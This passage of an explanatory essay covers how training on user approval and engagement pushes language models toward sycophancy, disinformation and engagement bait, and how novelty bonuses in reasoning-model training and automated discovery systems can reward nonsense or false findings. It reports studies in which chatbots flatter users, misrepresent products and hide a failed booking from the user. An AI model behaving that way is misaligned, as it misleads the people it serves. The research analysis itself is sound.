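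Training Qwen with text feedback produced the most striking result, a 189% increase in disinformation, from about 17 faulty posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024 articles. Llama, trained in the same way, went from about 80 to 57. El and Zou report an average increase of 71% across both models and both methods, but this is an average of percentage changes, which gives great weight to Qwen's low starting point. With text feedback, the average disinformation rate of the two models rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. Training for approval seems to have brought the two models' rates closer together as much as it raised them.

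"Disinformation" here also means only numbers or other quantitative claims that GPT-4o judged to be missing from the source. One trained model, for example, wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. The check would miss an invented quotation, and it would count a correct figure from another source as disinformation.

El and Zou compared GPT-4o's judgments with their own on 20 examples of each fault. For disinformation on social media, GPT-4o disagreed with them on two. A sample this small can't show how reliable GPT-4o is when faults are rare. If it wrongly flagged 2% of accurate posts, those errors alone would exceed the 1.66% of posts it flagged for the original Qwen model.

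The results also depended on the simulated audience. In the main experiment, its members had short biographies, some taken from films. When El and Zou replaced these with details such as age, education and income, populism still rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

El and Zou tested whether the gains would carry over to real people by showing participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches, one from before the model was trained with text feedback and one from after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treats each choice as independent, but the choices came from 38 people judging 49 products, so the result is less certain than the test implies. The experiment also covered only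 one of the two models and one of the three tasks.

Nearly all of the trained pitches' gain in share of wins must have come from something other than misrepresentation, such as livelier writing. Training raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each additional misleading pitch won every contest instead of half of them, this would add only 0.16 points to the share of wins, which rose by 5.93 points. This is fairly encouraging, because it suggests that a company could remove the false claims and keep most of the sales.

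### Replies that invite another message

Approval reflects how a user judges an answer he already has, while engagement depends on whether he sends another message. A chatbot can encourage him to send one by leaving something out. For example, a user who asks how to rake his yard might get five sensible steps and an offer to reveal a trick that halves the work. He has to send a second message to get the trick, which could have been the sixth step. The offer works like a clickbait headline and causes the delay that Hébert and Zhong's model predicts.

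ChatGPT produced replies like this in early 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe a 16 March update to GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". Some users suspected that OpenAI had trained its models to prolong conversations.

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that ChatGPT's teasers probably come from its system prompt rather than from training. The researcher asked OpenAI's GPT-5 models 450 times how to rake a yard, without a system prompt, and never got a teaser. There were also none in 864 replies to other questions from eight OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. On the ChatGPT website, the teasers seemed to start in several models at once, and the researcher could no longer produce them on 17 March. This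 looks more like a change in the models' shared instructions than the result of training each one.

The author acknowledges that the test doesn't show whether training had made the models likely to respond to such instructions with teasers. Still, the evidence from the test is better than the evidence for the suspicion it addresses, because replies alone can't show why a model wrote them. The test also distinguishes teasers from ordinary offers of help. GPT-5.4 mini offered to do related work in 71% of its replies, but an offer to draft a shopping list after answering a question about rakes doesn't withhold part of the answer.

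OpenAI has a growing commercial reason to want longer conversations. In February 2026 it began testing advertisements for some American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. The company says advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers, but a service that earns money from advertisements has some of the same incentives as the platforms in the economic models.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for flattery, excessive deference, "engagement hooks" and six other behaviours that might encourage unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. An engagement hook is any tactic that prolongs a conversation or encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for. The researchers used 969 opening messages, some written by ChatGPT users and others adapted from real conversations. Another model judged whether each reply broke the rules that the opening message might lead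 a model to break.

The models differed widely. Grok-3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, did so in 13.8%. The rate was 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and around 60% for the DeepSeek and Qwen models. Flattery was among the most common faults, appearing in 54% of the relevant checks across all the models. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference, which suggests that its flattery was not caused by too little reasoning.

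Ordinary conversations would produce lower rates, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led older models to break the rules. The overall figures also include faults that have little to do with engagement, such as failing to tell a confused user that he is talking to a machine. A broken rule is also not proof of harm or inaccuracy, since a chatbot can compliment a user and still answer correctly.

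Huang and colleagues also found the improvement on 229 longer conversations, where Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest rates. They did not publish which conversations they had chosen. The conversations come from a public collection, so developers could have trained on them, but not on the researchers' selection or labels. This makes it less likely that the newer models do well only on the published messages.

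Some of the behaviours on the list are associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of people, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long on average. Lonely or infatuated people may write more anyway, so this doesn't show that romance kept them talking. But whatever the cause, a company that rewarded a chatbot for long conversations would also be rewarding it for romantic messages.

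### Remedies and their results

The most direct remedy is to reward accuracy separately from approval. Wen and colleagues could do this because their questions had known answers. Longer answers are harder to score because they contain many claims, some more important than others. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Xilun Chen and colleagues checked each claim automatically. Rewarding accuracy alone encouraged less detailed or less relevant answers, since a model can avoid errors by making few claims, so they also rewarded detail and relevance. The model's rate of false claims then fell by about 23 percentage points on average, and its answers became more detailed.

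Another remedy is to ask for ratings later. A user whose chatbot falsely says it has booked his flight may give it a thumbs-up at once and discover the error only at the airport. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues showed evaluators a simulation of what happened after a user took the chatbot's advice, and then asked them to rate the advice. In tests that included shopping advice, models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ratings. The method should work best where consequences are easy to simulate, such as a buyer finding that a television lacks a feature he needed. It is much harder to simulate whether a restaurant will still be open in two years.

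Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. For the would-be restaurateur, whose flattering answers all score 1 point more than the frank ones, λ is 1, and the chance of flattery stays at 30%. The penalty doesn't remove the flattery that was there before. It also requires a system that can recognise agreement and knows when the user is wrong, which is difficult when he hints at his opinion or asks about something uncertain. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with this penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a cruder one reduced sycophancy.

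Williams and colleagues had less success with general safety measures. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and began to discourage the user from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. The filter had removed the lies it could detect, but users still rewarded the chatbot for hiding the error.

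Developers can also limit the role of user ratings. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so ratings can help a company find faults even if it doesn't train the model to get more thumbs-up. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model for bad behaviour even if users liked it.

OpenAI's later models do better on the tests by Huang and colleagues. GPT-4o broke the rules in 35% of checks on real messages and 42% on adapted ones, compared with 18% and 20% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of this difference arises because the rules were chosen based on the failures of three models, including GPT-4o. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the new release policy from that of other changes in training over the same period.

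## Novelty bonuses in the training of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems whose answers a program can check, which lets them reward a model for being right rather than for pleasing people. In mathematics, for example, the model attempts a problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. A right answer typically earns 1 and a wrong answer −1, regardless of the working.

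GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, then compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

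### Why rewarding right answers narrows what a model tries

Suppose only 1 in 100 of a model's attempts at a hard problem uses a method that would solve it. If the model makes eight attempts during training, there is a 92% chance that none of them uses that method, and then training can't reinforce it. Meanwhile, training makes methods that worked on other problems more common, so the rare method may become even rarer.

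Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, measured the effect of GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. GRPO raised the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt from 5.2% to 11.9%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 20 of the 30 at least once, and the trained model solved only 14.

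Part of the original model's lead may come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. A model that varies its guesses benefits more from this kind of luck. The narrowing also isn't inevitable, since a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics solved 21 problems before the same kind of training and 25 after it.

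Longer training can further reduce the variety of methods a reasoning model uses. In *Count Counts* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues extended a GRPO run from 120 steps to 260. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 40.5% to 41.0%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts fell from 65.8% to 61.6%. Researchers add bonuses for unusual outputs so that the model keeps using rarer methods.

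### Curiosity-Driven Exploration and its cap

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, introduced a method called Curiosity-Driven Exploration. Its first bonus, B, is the average surprisal of the tokens in a response, which the model computes from its own probabilities using natural logarithms. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

where r is the reward for the answer, α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that falls during training. Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1. The table shows the rewards for five made-up attempts with ω at 1. The typical probability is the geometric average over a response's tokens.

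| Attempt | Typical token probability | B | Reward without the cap | Reward with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, familiar | 90% | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Right, unusual | 75% | 0.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Wrong, familiar | 90% | 0.11 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Wrong, unusual | 75% | 0.29 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Wrong, nonsense | 0.1% | 6.91 | 5.91 | −0.67 |

Without the cap, the nonsense would score more than four times as high as the unusual right answer. With the cap, every wrong answer scores below zero and every right one scores at least 1. The bonus stops growing once the typical probability falls below 72%, so even stranger text doesn't increase it. A model picks tokens according to their probabilities, so it would seldom write pure nonsense at the start of training. A gradual drift towards nonsense is the more realistic danger.

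The cap limits the reward, but GRPO trains on the advantage. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong, and seven are familiar while one is nonsense. The rewards differ by only 0.23, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is also small. The nonsense attempt therefore gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single right answer among seven wrong ones would get. Reducing ω doesn't help unless it is set to zero, because the division cancels it out.

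CDE's second bonus avoids this problem. It works with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a critic to predict the reward from a partly written response. Dai and colleagues gave the critic up to 16 outputs, trained them on different samples of the attempts, and used the standard deviation of their predictions as the bonus. This resembles the ensembles in the noisy-TV experiments, except that the outputs predict the reward instead of the next image. Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a third of the advantage, so it is zero when the advantage is zero.

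Both bonuses were tested on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 48.2% with plain GRPO to 50.6% when the first bonus was added. With PPO, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 47.7% using the first bonus and to 48.6% using a critic with 16 outputs. A critic with two outputs made almost no difference.

Dai and colleagues published no run without the cap, so their results can't show how much it contributes. They did test the weight ω. Keeping it constant gave 48.2% accuracy, no better than plain GRPO. The 50.6% came from a schedule that kept the bonus strong at first and then cut it sharply.

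The bonus also helped keep the model's confidence informative. Early in plain GRPO training, the model gave its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. This difference eventually vanished, but with the bonus it lasted throughout training. Users could then treat low confidence as a sign that an answer may be wrong.

*DiPO* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later found much smaller gains when it compared CDE with GRPO on three models and six mathematics tests. CDE scored 0.2 and 0.1 points higher on two Qwen3 models and 0.7 points lower on a Qwen2.5 model. The researchers were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned CDE as carefully as its inventors did, but a 2.4-point gain that nearly disappears when another group tests it is weak support for the bonus.

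### Counting unfamiliar text

An agent in a maze can count how often it visits each room, but counting is less useful for a language model because it rarely writes the same solution twice. Dai and colleagues tried grouping similar solutions and counting how many fell into each group, but most landed in the same group or neighbouring ones.

Zhang and colleagues' method, MERCI, estimates the counts with coin flips. Each time the model reaches a point in a solution, MERCI flips 20 virtual coins, scoring heads as 1 and tails as −1. It then trains a second network to predict the flips from the text so far. After one visit, the network can memorise the flips, so its squared outputs average 1. After four visits, its best prediction for each coin is the average of that coin's four flips, and the squares of these predictions average 1/4. The squared output therefore estimates 1/N, where N is the number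 of visits, so it is largest for unfamiliar text.

On mathematics problems, the network gave high scores to unusual lines of reasoning but also to Python code, which the model had no means of running. MERCI therefore applies three filters. The first keeps only the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each solution. The second keeps only those that occur in runs. The third removes bonuses for code, meaningless repetition and rare characters. A cap then limits the bonus to half the size of the advantage, so a negative advantage stays negative (−0.58 can rise to −0.29 at most).

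With all these safeguards, MERCI raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 42.2%. Without the third filter, accuracy fell to 38.9%, below plain GRPO, even though the cap still applied. This is good evidence that even a small bonus can do harm if it rewards the wrong text. The filter also works only if someone knows in advance which text is irrelevant. For example, Python code is irrelevant in these problems but is what the user wants in a programming task.

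MERCI's cap reduces the bonus to zero when all the attempts are wrong, because the advantage is then zero. This avoids rewarding nonsense, but it also means the model gets no reward for trying something new on problems it can't yet solve.

### Entropy and later perplexity methods

Cheng and colleagues reward entropy, which here means the model's uncertainty about the next token before it picks one. They found that entropy was higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checked its work. Their method adds a bonus to each token's advantage A:

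min(α × entropy, |A|/κ)

They set κ to 2, so the bonus is at most half the size of the advantage.

The older approach, entropy regularisation, directly rewards a model's uncertainty. Used alone, it would favour choosing tokens at random. When Cheng and colleagues added it to the usual reward, entropy spiked late in training. Their own method adds a bonus based on entropy but treats entropy as a fixed number during each update, so it does not directly reward uncertainty. As training reinforces a token, the model becomes more certain of it and the bonus shrinks. After 2,000 steps with this method, entropy was 0.17, half its value under plain GRPO.

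The method therefore makes a model more decisive at turning points in an argument, rather than more random. With 256 attempts at each AIME problem, the model solved 17 of the 30, recovering half of what GRPO had lost. The advantage over entropy regularisation was less consistent. In single attempts, Cheng and colleagues' method was more accurate on three of four tests, but on AIME 2024 it scored 12.6%, against 16.0% for entropy regularisation.

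DiPO, developed by Li and colleagues, adjusts rewards using perplexity, which rises with a response's average surprisal. It does this only when a model's attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong. It uses recent attempts to find the perplexity level that best separates right answers from wrong ones. If all the attempts at a problem are wrong and their average perplexity is below this level, the model is confidently wrong, and DiPO gives the least probable attempt a reward of 1. If all are right but their average perplexity is above the level, DiPO gives the least probable attempt a reward of 0.

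The first rule rewards an answer that the checker has marked wrong, and the least likely of eight wrong answers could be nonsense. DiPO limits this risk by acting only on one side of the threshold and giving the altered rewards a weight of 0.1. Average accuracy rose from 49.4% to 50.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 53.2% to 54.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

When Li and colleagues removed the threshold, accuracy fell to 47.2% and 51.4%, below the models without any bonus. When they also used perplexity itself as the reward in these groups, accuracy was 47.6% and 50.9%, again below the models without a bonus. The second result fits the arithmetic of CDE's all-wrong group, where a tiny difference in reward becomes a large advantage.

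### What each bonus would reward on its own

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems without using the answers, so they had no checker. A simple substitute is to reward the answer that a model gives most often, but the model could then earn the reward by answering "0" to everything. Their method, CoVo, also uses the working. After each step, it measures which candidate answer the model gives the highest probability. A solution scores well if its own final answer is the most likely one after most steps and it settles on that answer early.

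CoVo adds a curiosity term to keep the model producing different solutions to compare. The term is the average surprisal of a step's tokens minus ln(D + 1), where D measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating every token as equally likely. The subtraction is meant to stop a few very improbable tokens from dominating the reward. With 150,000 possible tokens, however, the amount subtracted can't exceed about 2.6. A string of tokens with a typical probability of 1 in 1,000 would still earn at least 4.3, while the score for consistent reasoning can't exceed 1. CoVo probably avoids this problem because a trained model seldom writes such strings.

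| Bonus | What it measures | What it could reward if used alone | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE, first bonus | Improbability of the response | Incoherent text | Cap at a third of the reward, and a falling weight |
| CDE, second bonus | Disagreement about the expected reward | Unfamiliar responses, right or wrong | Cap at a third of the advantage |
| MERCI | Rarity of the text so far | Irrelevant code and odd characters | Filters, and a cap at half the advantage |
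| Cheng and colleagues' entropy bonus | Uncertainty about the next token | Whatever the model writes when unsure | Cap at half the advantage, and a bonus that shrinks with confidence |
| DiPO | Improbability when all attempts are right or all wrong | The strangest wrong answer | Threshold and low weight |
| CoVo's curiosity term | Improbability of each step | Strings of improbable tokens | Subtraction based on the model's certainty |

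*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), notes that no study has compared the main bonuses of this kind on a shared benchmark, so it is too early to rank them. The survey also warns that a model can write many solutions that look different but follow the same strategy. Replacing "therefore" with "whence" throughout a proof, for example, makes the text less probable without introducing a new idea.

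### Do these bonuses measure the wrong thing?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. They argue that a curious agent must, among other things, predict how its environment will respond to its actions, and then act where it expects those predictions to improve. But CDE's perplexity bonus and CoVo's curiosity term measure only how varied the model's own text is. In 1991, Schmidhuber, a co-author of the paper, proposed rewarding improved predictions.

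A bonus for varied text encourages a model to produce many different explanations, but it doesn't help establish which one is right. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this variety can be useful, since it broadens the search and helps a model escape from a mediocre answer. However, a chemist who has written down twenty explanations for why a solution turned blue still has to work out which experiment would best separate two of them, and then run it.

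A defender of the bonuses could reply that they make the model try more explanations, which the answer checker then grades. In self-contained mathematics, the model also has no outside world to investigate. Zhang and colleagues point out in the paper on MERCI that when a model adds a token, the next state is just the old text plus that token. The main thing left to learn is which solutions will earn the reward.

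I find no good answer to this reply for problems with checkable answers, and CDE's second bonus makes it stronger.

It measures disagreement among predictions of how the checker will mark a response, and that mark is something outside the model's text. Amayuelas and colleagues would probably still not call it curiosity, because they require an agent to improve its predictions while it investigates, and the critic improves between rounds of training.

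However, the checker marks only the final answer, so it can reward bad reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. With the rewards in the CDE example, a bizarre argument that ends in a lucky guess could receive 1.29, while a sound but familiar proof receives 1.11.

### When no program can check the answer

Without a checker, a novelty bonus can reward a new mistake as readily as a new truth. Suppose a model's reasoning consistently leads to the answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia. CoVo would reward that answer. The curiosity term might lead the model to suggest other cities, but it would not favour Canberra, the correct answer, over Perth.

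CoVo's results show that agreement can replace a checker when a model is already right fairly often. With worked examples in its prompt, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 65.4% on a mathematics test. CoVo raised this to 68.2%, slightly above the 67.4% GRPO reached with the correct answers. Scores rose less on questions that depend more on knowledge, from 30.8% to 31.7% on hard science questions and from 75.3% to 75.7% on common-sense questions.

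Researchers have tested these bonuses on mathematics, database queries, calls to software tools and questions with set answers, using models with at most 8 billion parameters. These tests don't show how the bonuses would affect essays or restaurant advice. Researchers could start with factual questions, hide the answers during training, and compare models trained with and without a bonus. If the bonus made answers more varied but no more accurate, it would be adding novelty without information.

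For open-ended writing, developers would probably have to combine the bonus with a reward based on people's approval. A wider search could then help the model find a clearer way to tell the would-be restaurateur about his risks, but also new ways to flatter him. If he liked the flattery better, training would reinforce it.

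## AI systems that search for surprising scientific findings

A model that has no list of correct answers to learn from can still check its ideas against data, though statistical tests sometimes support a false hypothesis or miss a true one. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, AutoDiscovery, that uses such tests to look for surprising findings. The user gives it a dataset but no question. The system proposes a hypothesis, tests it, and earns a reward if the result changes a language model's belief enough. This change in belief is called Bayesian surprise, a measure Itti and Baldi used to study eye movements.

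### How AutoDiscovery chooses what to test

Several copies of a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, share the work. One proposes an experiment that can be done with the data, and another predicts its outcome, which becomes the hypothesis. A third writes a program to test the hypothesis and has up to six attempts to make it run. Others interpret the output and check that the program followed the plan.

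The system asks GPT-4o 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, runs the test, shows GPT-4o the result and asks 30 times again. If a is the number of "true" answers before the test and b the number after it, then

belief before = (1 + a) / 32

belief after = (1 + a + b) / 62

The search earns a reward of 1 if GPT-4o's belief in a hypothesis reaches or crosses 50% after a test, and 0 otherwise. For the hypothesis that heavier people save less money, GPT-4o might answer "true" 24 times before the test but only 3 times after it. Its belief would then fall from 78% to 45%, which counts as a surprise.

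A fall from 16 "true" answers to 14 would earn the same reward, although it moves the belief only from 53% to 50%. If GPT-4o answered "true" half the time both before and after the test, random differences between the two sets of answers would earn the reward about 35% of the time. In February 2026 Agarwal and colleagues replaced this rule with a reward that grows with the size of the change. They also let the model choose among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because mild beliefs had tended to look like strong ones.

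The formula keeps the earlier answers in the total so that new evidence doesn't erase the prior belief. In one test, GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan started at 96%. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers alone implied a belief of 51%. Including the earlier answers gave 74%. But the formula gives the two sets of answers equal weight whether the dataset describes 80 people or 80,000, so GPT-4o has to account for the strength of the evidence.

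To decide what to try next, the system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis builds on earlier ones. It gives each branch the score

(surprises / hypotheses tried) + C × √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of hypotheses tried in the branch, N is the number tried in the larger branch it belongs to, and C sets how much the system explores. Suppose one branch has produced 10 surprises in 40 attempts and another has produced 1 in 4. Both have a success rate of 25%, but with C at 1 and N at 44 the first scores 0.68 and the second 1.63. The system therefore tries the second branch, for the same reason that the gambler should give a little-used slot machine another chance.

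Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. All the methods used the same reward, so the comparison shows that tree search is good at earning the reward but doesn't test whether the reward leads to better science. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, a simpler search that always followed the best branch did equally well.

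### What people made of the findings

Agarwal and colleagues also compared their reward with three others, which came from asking GPT-4o directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. They paid people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject to rate over 500 hypotheses from four datasets, with three people rating each one. Interest and usefulness are on a scale from 0 to 1.

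| Reward used in the search | Findings that surprised people | Interest | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in GPT-4o's belief | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o's rating of surprise | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o's rating of interest | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o's rating of usefulness | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change in belief clearly worked better than asking the model what was surprising. The result also held among people who knew the subject well, and they found 62% of the findings surprising. Yet findings that were six times as likely to surprise people were no more useful to them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. But surprise may also not make a finding more useful. The ratings can't settle this, because people rated nearly everything highly and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

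Survey participants rated how strongly they believed each hypothesis, but weren't asked whether the result surprised them. A finding presumably counted as surprising if their belief differed from the system's conclusion. In that case, the 67% includes any findings that people rightly doubted and the system got wrong.

Members of the research team examined 175 of the system's experiments, all from a single dataset on body weight, income and saving, and judged about 98% of them to be both sensible and correctly programmed. They checked only whether each experiment could test its hypothesis and whether the program followed the plan, so an experiment could pass and still give the wrong answer by chance.

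### Why a search for surprise collects errors

How far to trust a positive result depends on how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. If a share t of the hypotheses is true, then

chance that a positive result is right = (t × power) / (t × power + (1 − t) × f)

where power is the chance of detecting a real effect and f is the chance of a false positive. Take 1,000 hypotheses, a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If 1 in 10 is true, the tests find 80 of the 100 real effects and produce 45 false positives, so 64% of the positive results are right. If only 1 in 100 is true, they find 8 real effects and produce about 50 false positives, and just 14% are right. The tests are equally good in both cases.

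A system that searches for surprising findings favors results that were improbable beforehand, which are also the most likely to be wrong. If a system tests 250 hypotheses that each have a 90% chance of being true and 250 that each have a 5% chance, and it judges these chances correctly, about 225 hypotheses in the first group and 12 or 13 in the second can be expected to be true.

| Hypotheses | Result of the test | Surprising? | Number of results | Share that are right |
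|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably true | Positive | No | 181 | 99% |
| Probably true | Negative | Yes | 69 | 35% |
| Probably false | Positive | Yes | 22 | 46% |
| Probably false | Negative | No | 228 | 99% |

Of the 500 results, 88% are right, but only 37% of the surprising ones are. The surprising results account for 94% of all the errors, so a reader who sees only those would get a much less accurate picture of the data than one who sees a random sample.

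The second row matters most for AutoDiscovery, because more of its surprises came from hypotheses that GPT-4o believed and the test did not support. In these cases the main danger is a missed effect rather than a false positive, and small datasets make missed effects more likely. One of the system's example analyses used data from 80 brain donors to test whether education changes the link between Alzheimer's disease and memory. It found no sign of such a change, but with so few people it could easily have missed a modest effect.

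The table assumes that the system's beliefs are accurate, and GPT-4o's may not be. If half of the hypotheses it considered improbable were true, 94% of the positive results for them would be right. A surprise therefore means that either the model's belief or the test was probably wrong, and the system gets the same reward in both cases. Agarwal and colleagues count it in the system's favour that people with scientific training were also surprised, since this suggests that the findings are new to people as well as to GPT-4o. But it also means that those people doubted the results, which is a reason for caution.

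The best way to find out whether a surprising finding is right is to repeat the test on new data. If 1 in 100 hypotheses is true, a second positive result raises the chance that the finding is right from 14% to 72%. A system could do this automatically by setting aside part of each dataset and rewarding a surprising finding only if it reappears there.

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

If none of 500 hypotheses were true, tests with a false-positive rate of 5% would still produce 25 positive results on average. Agarwal and colleagues describe no correction for this, although one example output appears to adjust for several comparisons within a single experiment. Their instructions also encourage the model to build new variables and analyse subsets of the data, which makes chance patterns more likely to turn up. GPT-4o judges the results instead of applying a fixed threshold, so the actual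 false-positive rate is unknown.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so that each of 500 tests would have to meet a threshold of 0.01% instead of 5%. This prevents nearly all false positives but misses many real effects. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) tests a more flexible method called LORD. Each test uses up some of the permitted error and each discovery restores some, so the threshold becomes stricter during a long run of failures and looser after a success.

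Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true. Without correction, the tests found 64% of the real effects, but 41% of the reported discoveries were false. With the LORD correction, 1.1% of the reported discoveries were false, but the tests found 29% of the real effects. The correction therefore removed about 90 false discoveries and lost about 70 true ones. This is worthwhile if each discovery leads to an expensive clinical trial, but perhaps not if a second test costs a few pence.

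Such corrections don't help if the tests themselves are faulty. Sargsyan found that a common way of comparing two prediction methods, which reuses the same data in overlapping portions, gave a false positive 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A test on separate data had a false positive rate of 5%. The remedy is to test each hypothesis on data that no earlier test has used, but dividing the dataset among 500 hypotheses would leave little data for each.

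AI Scientist, Agent Laboratory and similar systems run whole research projects and write papers about them. According to Sargsyan's review, they don't correct for the number of hypotheses they test either.

### Rating ideas before anyone tests them

When an idea can't be tested on an existing dataset, testing it may take months, so developers often have a model judge which ideas are worth testing. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared such judgements with those of working scientists. They took the puzzle from a recent paper by each scientist and had 26 language models propose hypotheses to explain it. The scientist then rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. The survey produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings, mostly in biology and medicine.

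Bao and colleagues tested automated measures of novelty on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, counting how often each measure picked the one that the scientist had considered more novel. The measures included unusual word combinations, distance in meaning and improbability under a language model, and all did about as well as chance. This is a problem for any system that would use one of them as a reward. Novelty for a scientist depends on what researchers in the field already know, which the wording of a hypothesis barely reflects.

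Language models that rated the ideas did little better. They placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists gave weak ideas low marks. The models also gave higher scores to ideas written by AI. On a scale from 1 to 9, DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the scientists' own hypotheses 6.20. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists rated only the AI hypotheses, so we can't tell from the survey which kind was more novel. But a system that generates ideas with one model and scores them with another could easily report progress that scientists wouldn't recognise.

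A model can learn some of this judgement. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' ratings, and it then picked the more novel biology hypothesis 69% of the time. However, it learned what scientists consider novel, which may not turn out to be true.

A hypothesis's rated probability of being true influenced the scientists' willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did. Bao and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, which may narrow the range of questions that scientists ask. Favoring plausible hypotheses is also sensible, because a positive result is less likely to be false when the hypothesis was plausible to begin with.

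The models also rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Scientists did so in only 0.8% of their papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a scientist proposed such a null hypothesis, no model matched it. This may be partly because journals publish few negative results for models to learn from. Null hypotheses are useful in a search for surprising findings because learning that a trusted treatment does nothing would change many people's beliefs. AutoDiscovery finds such results indirectly, when it predicts an effect and the test fails to detect one. But a system trying to show that an effect is absent would need enough data to rule out all but the smallest effects.

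Research ideas can also seem better as proposals than they prove to be when carried out. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had over 100 researchers write or review ideas for language-model research, and reviewers judged the AI's ideas more novel than those of human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources, which took each researcher more than 100 hours. Reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing whether each idea came from the AI or a human. Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ones, including for novelty, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared.

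This is better evidence than a survey of untested ideas, because reviewers could see how the ideas turned out when tested. It shows that a novelty score given before an experiment can favour the wrong ideas. But it covers only one field and models that are now well out of date, so it doesn't show that today's models have the same weakness.

### Choosing which results to report

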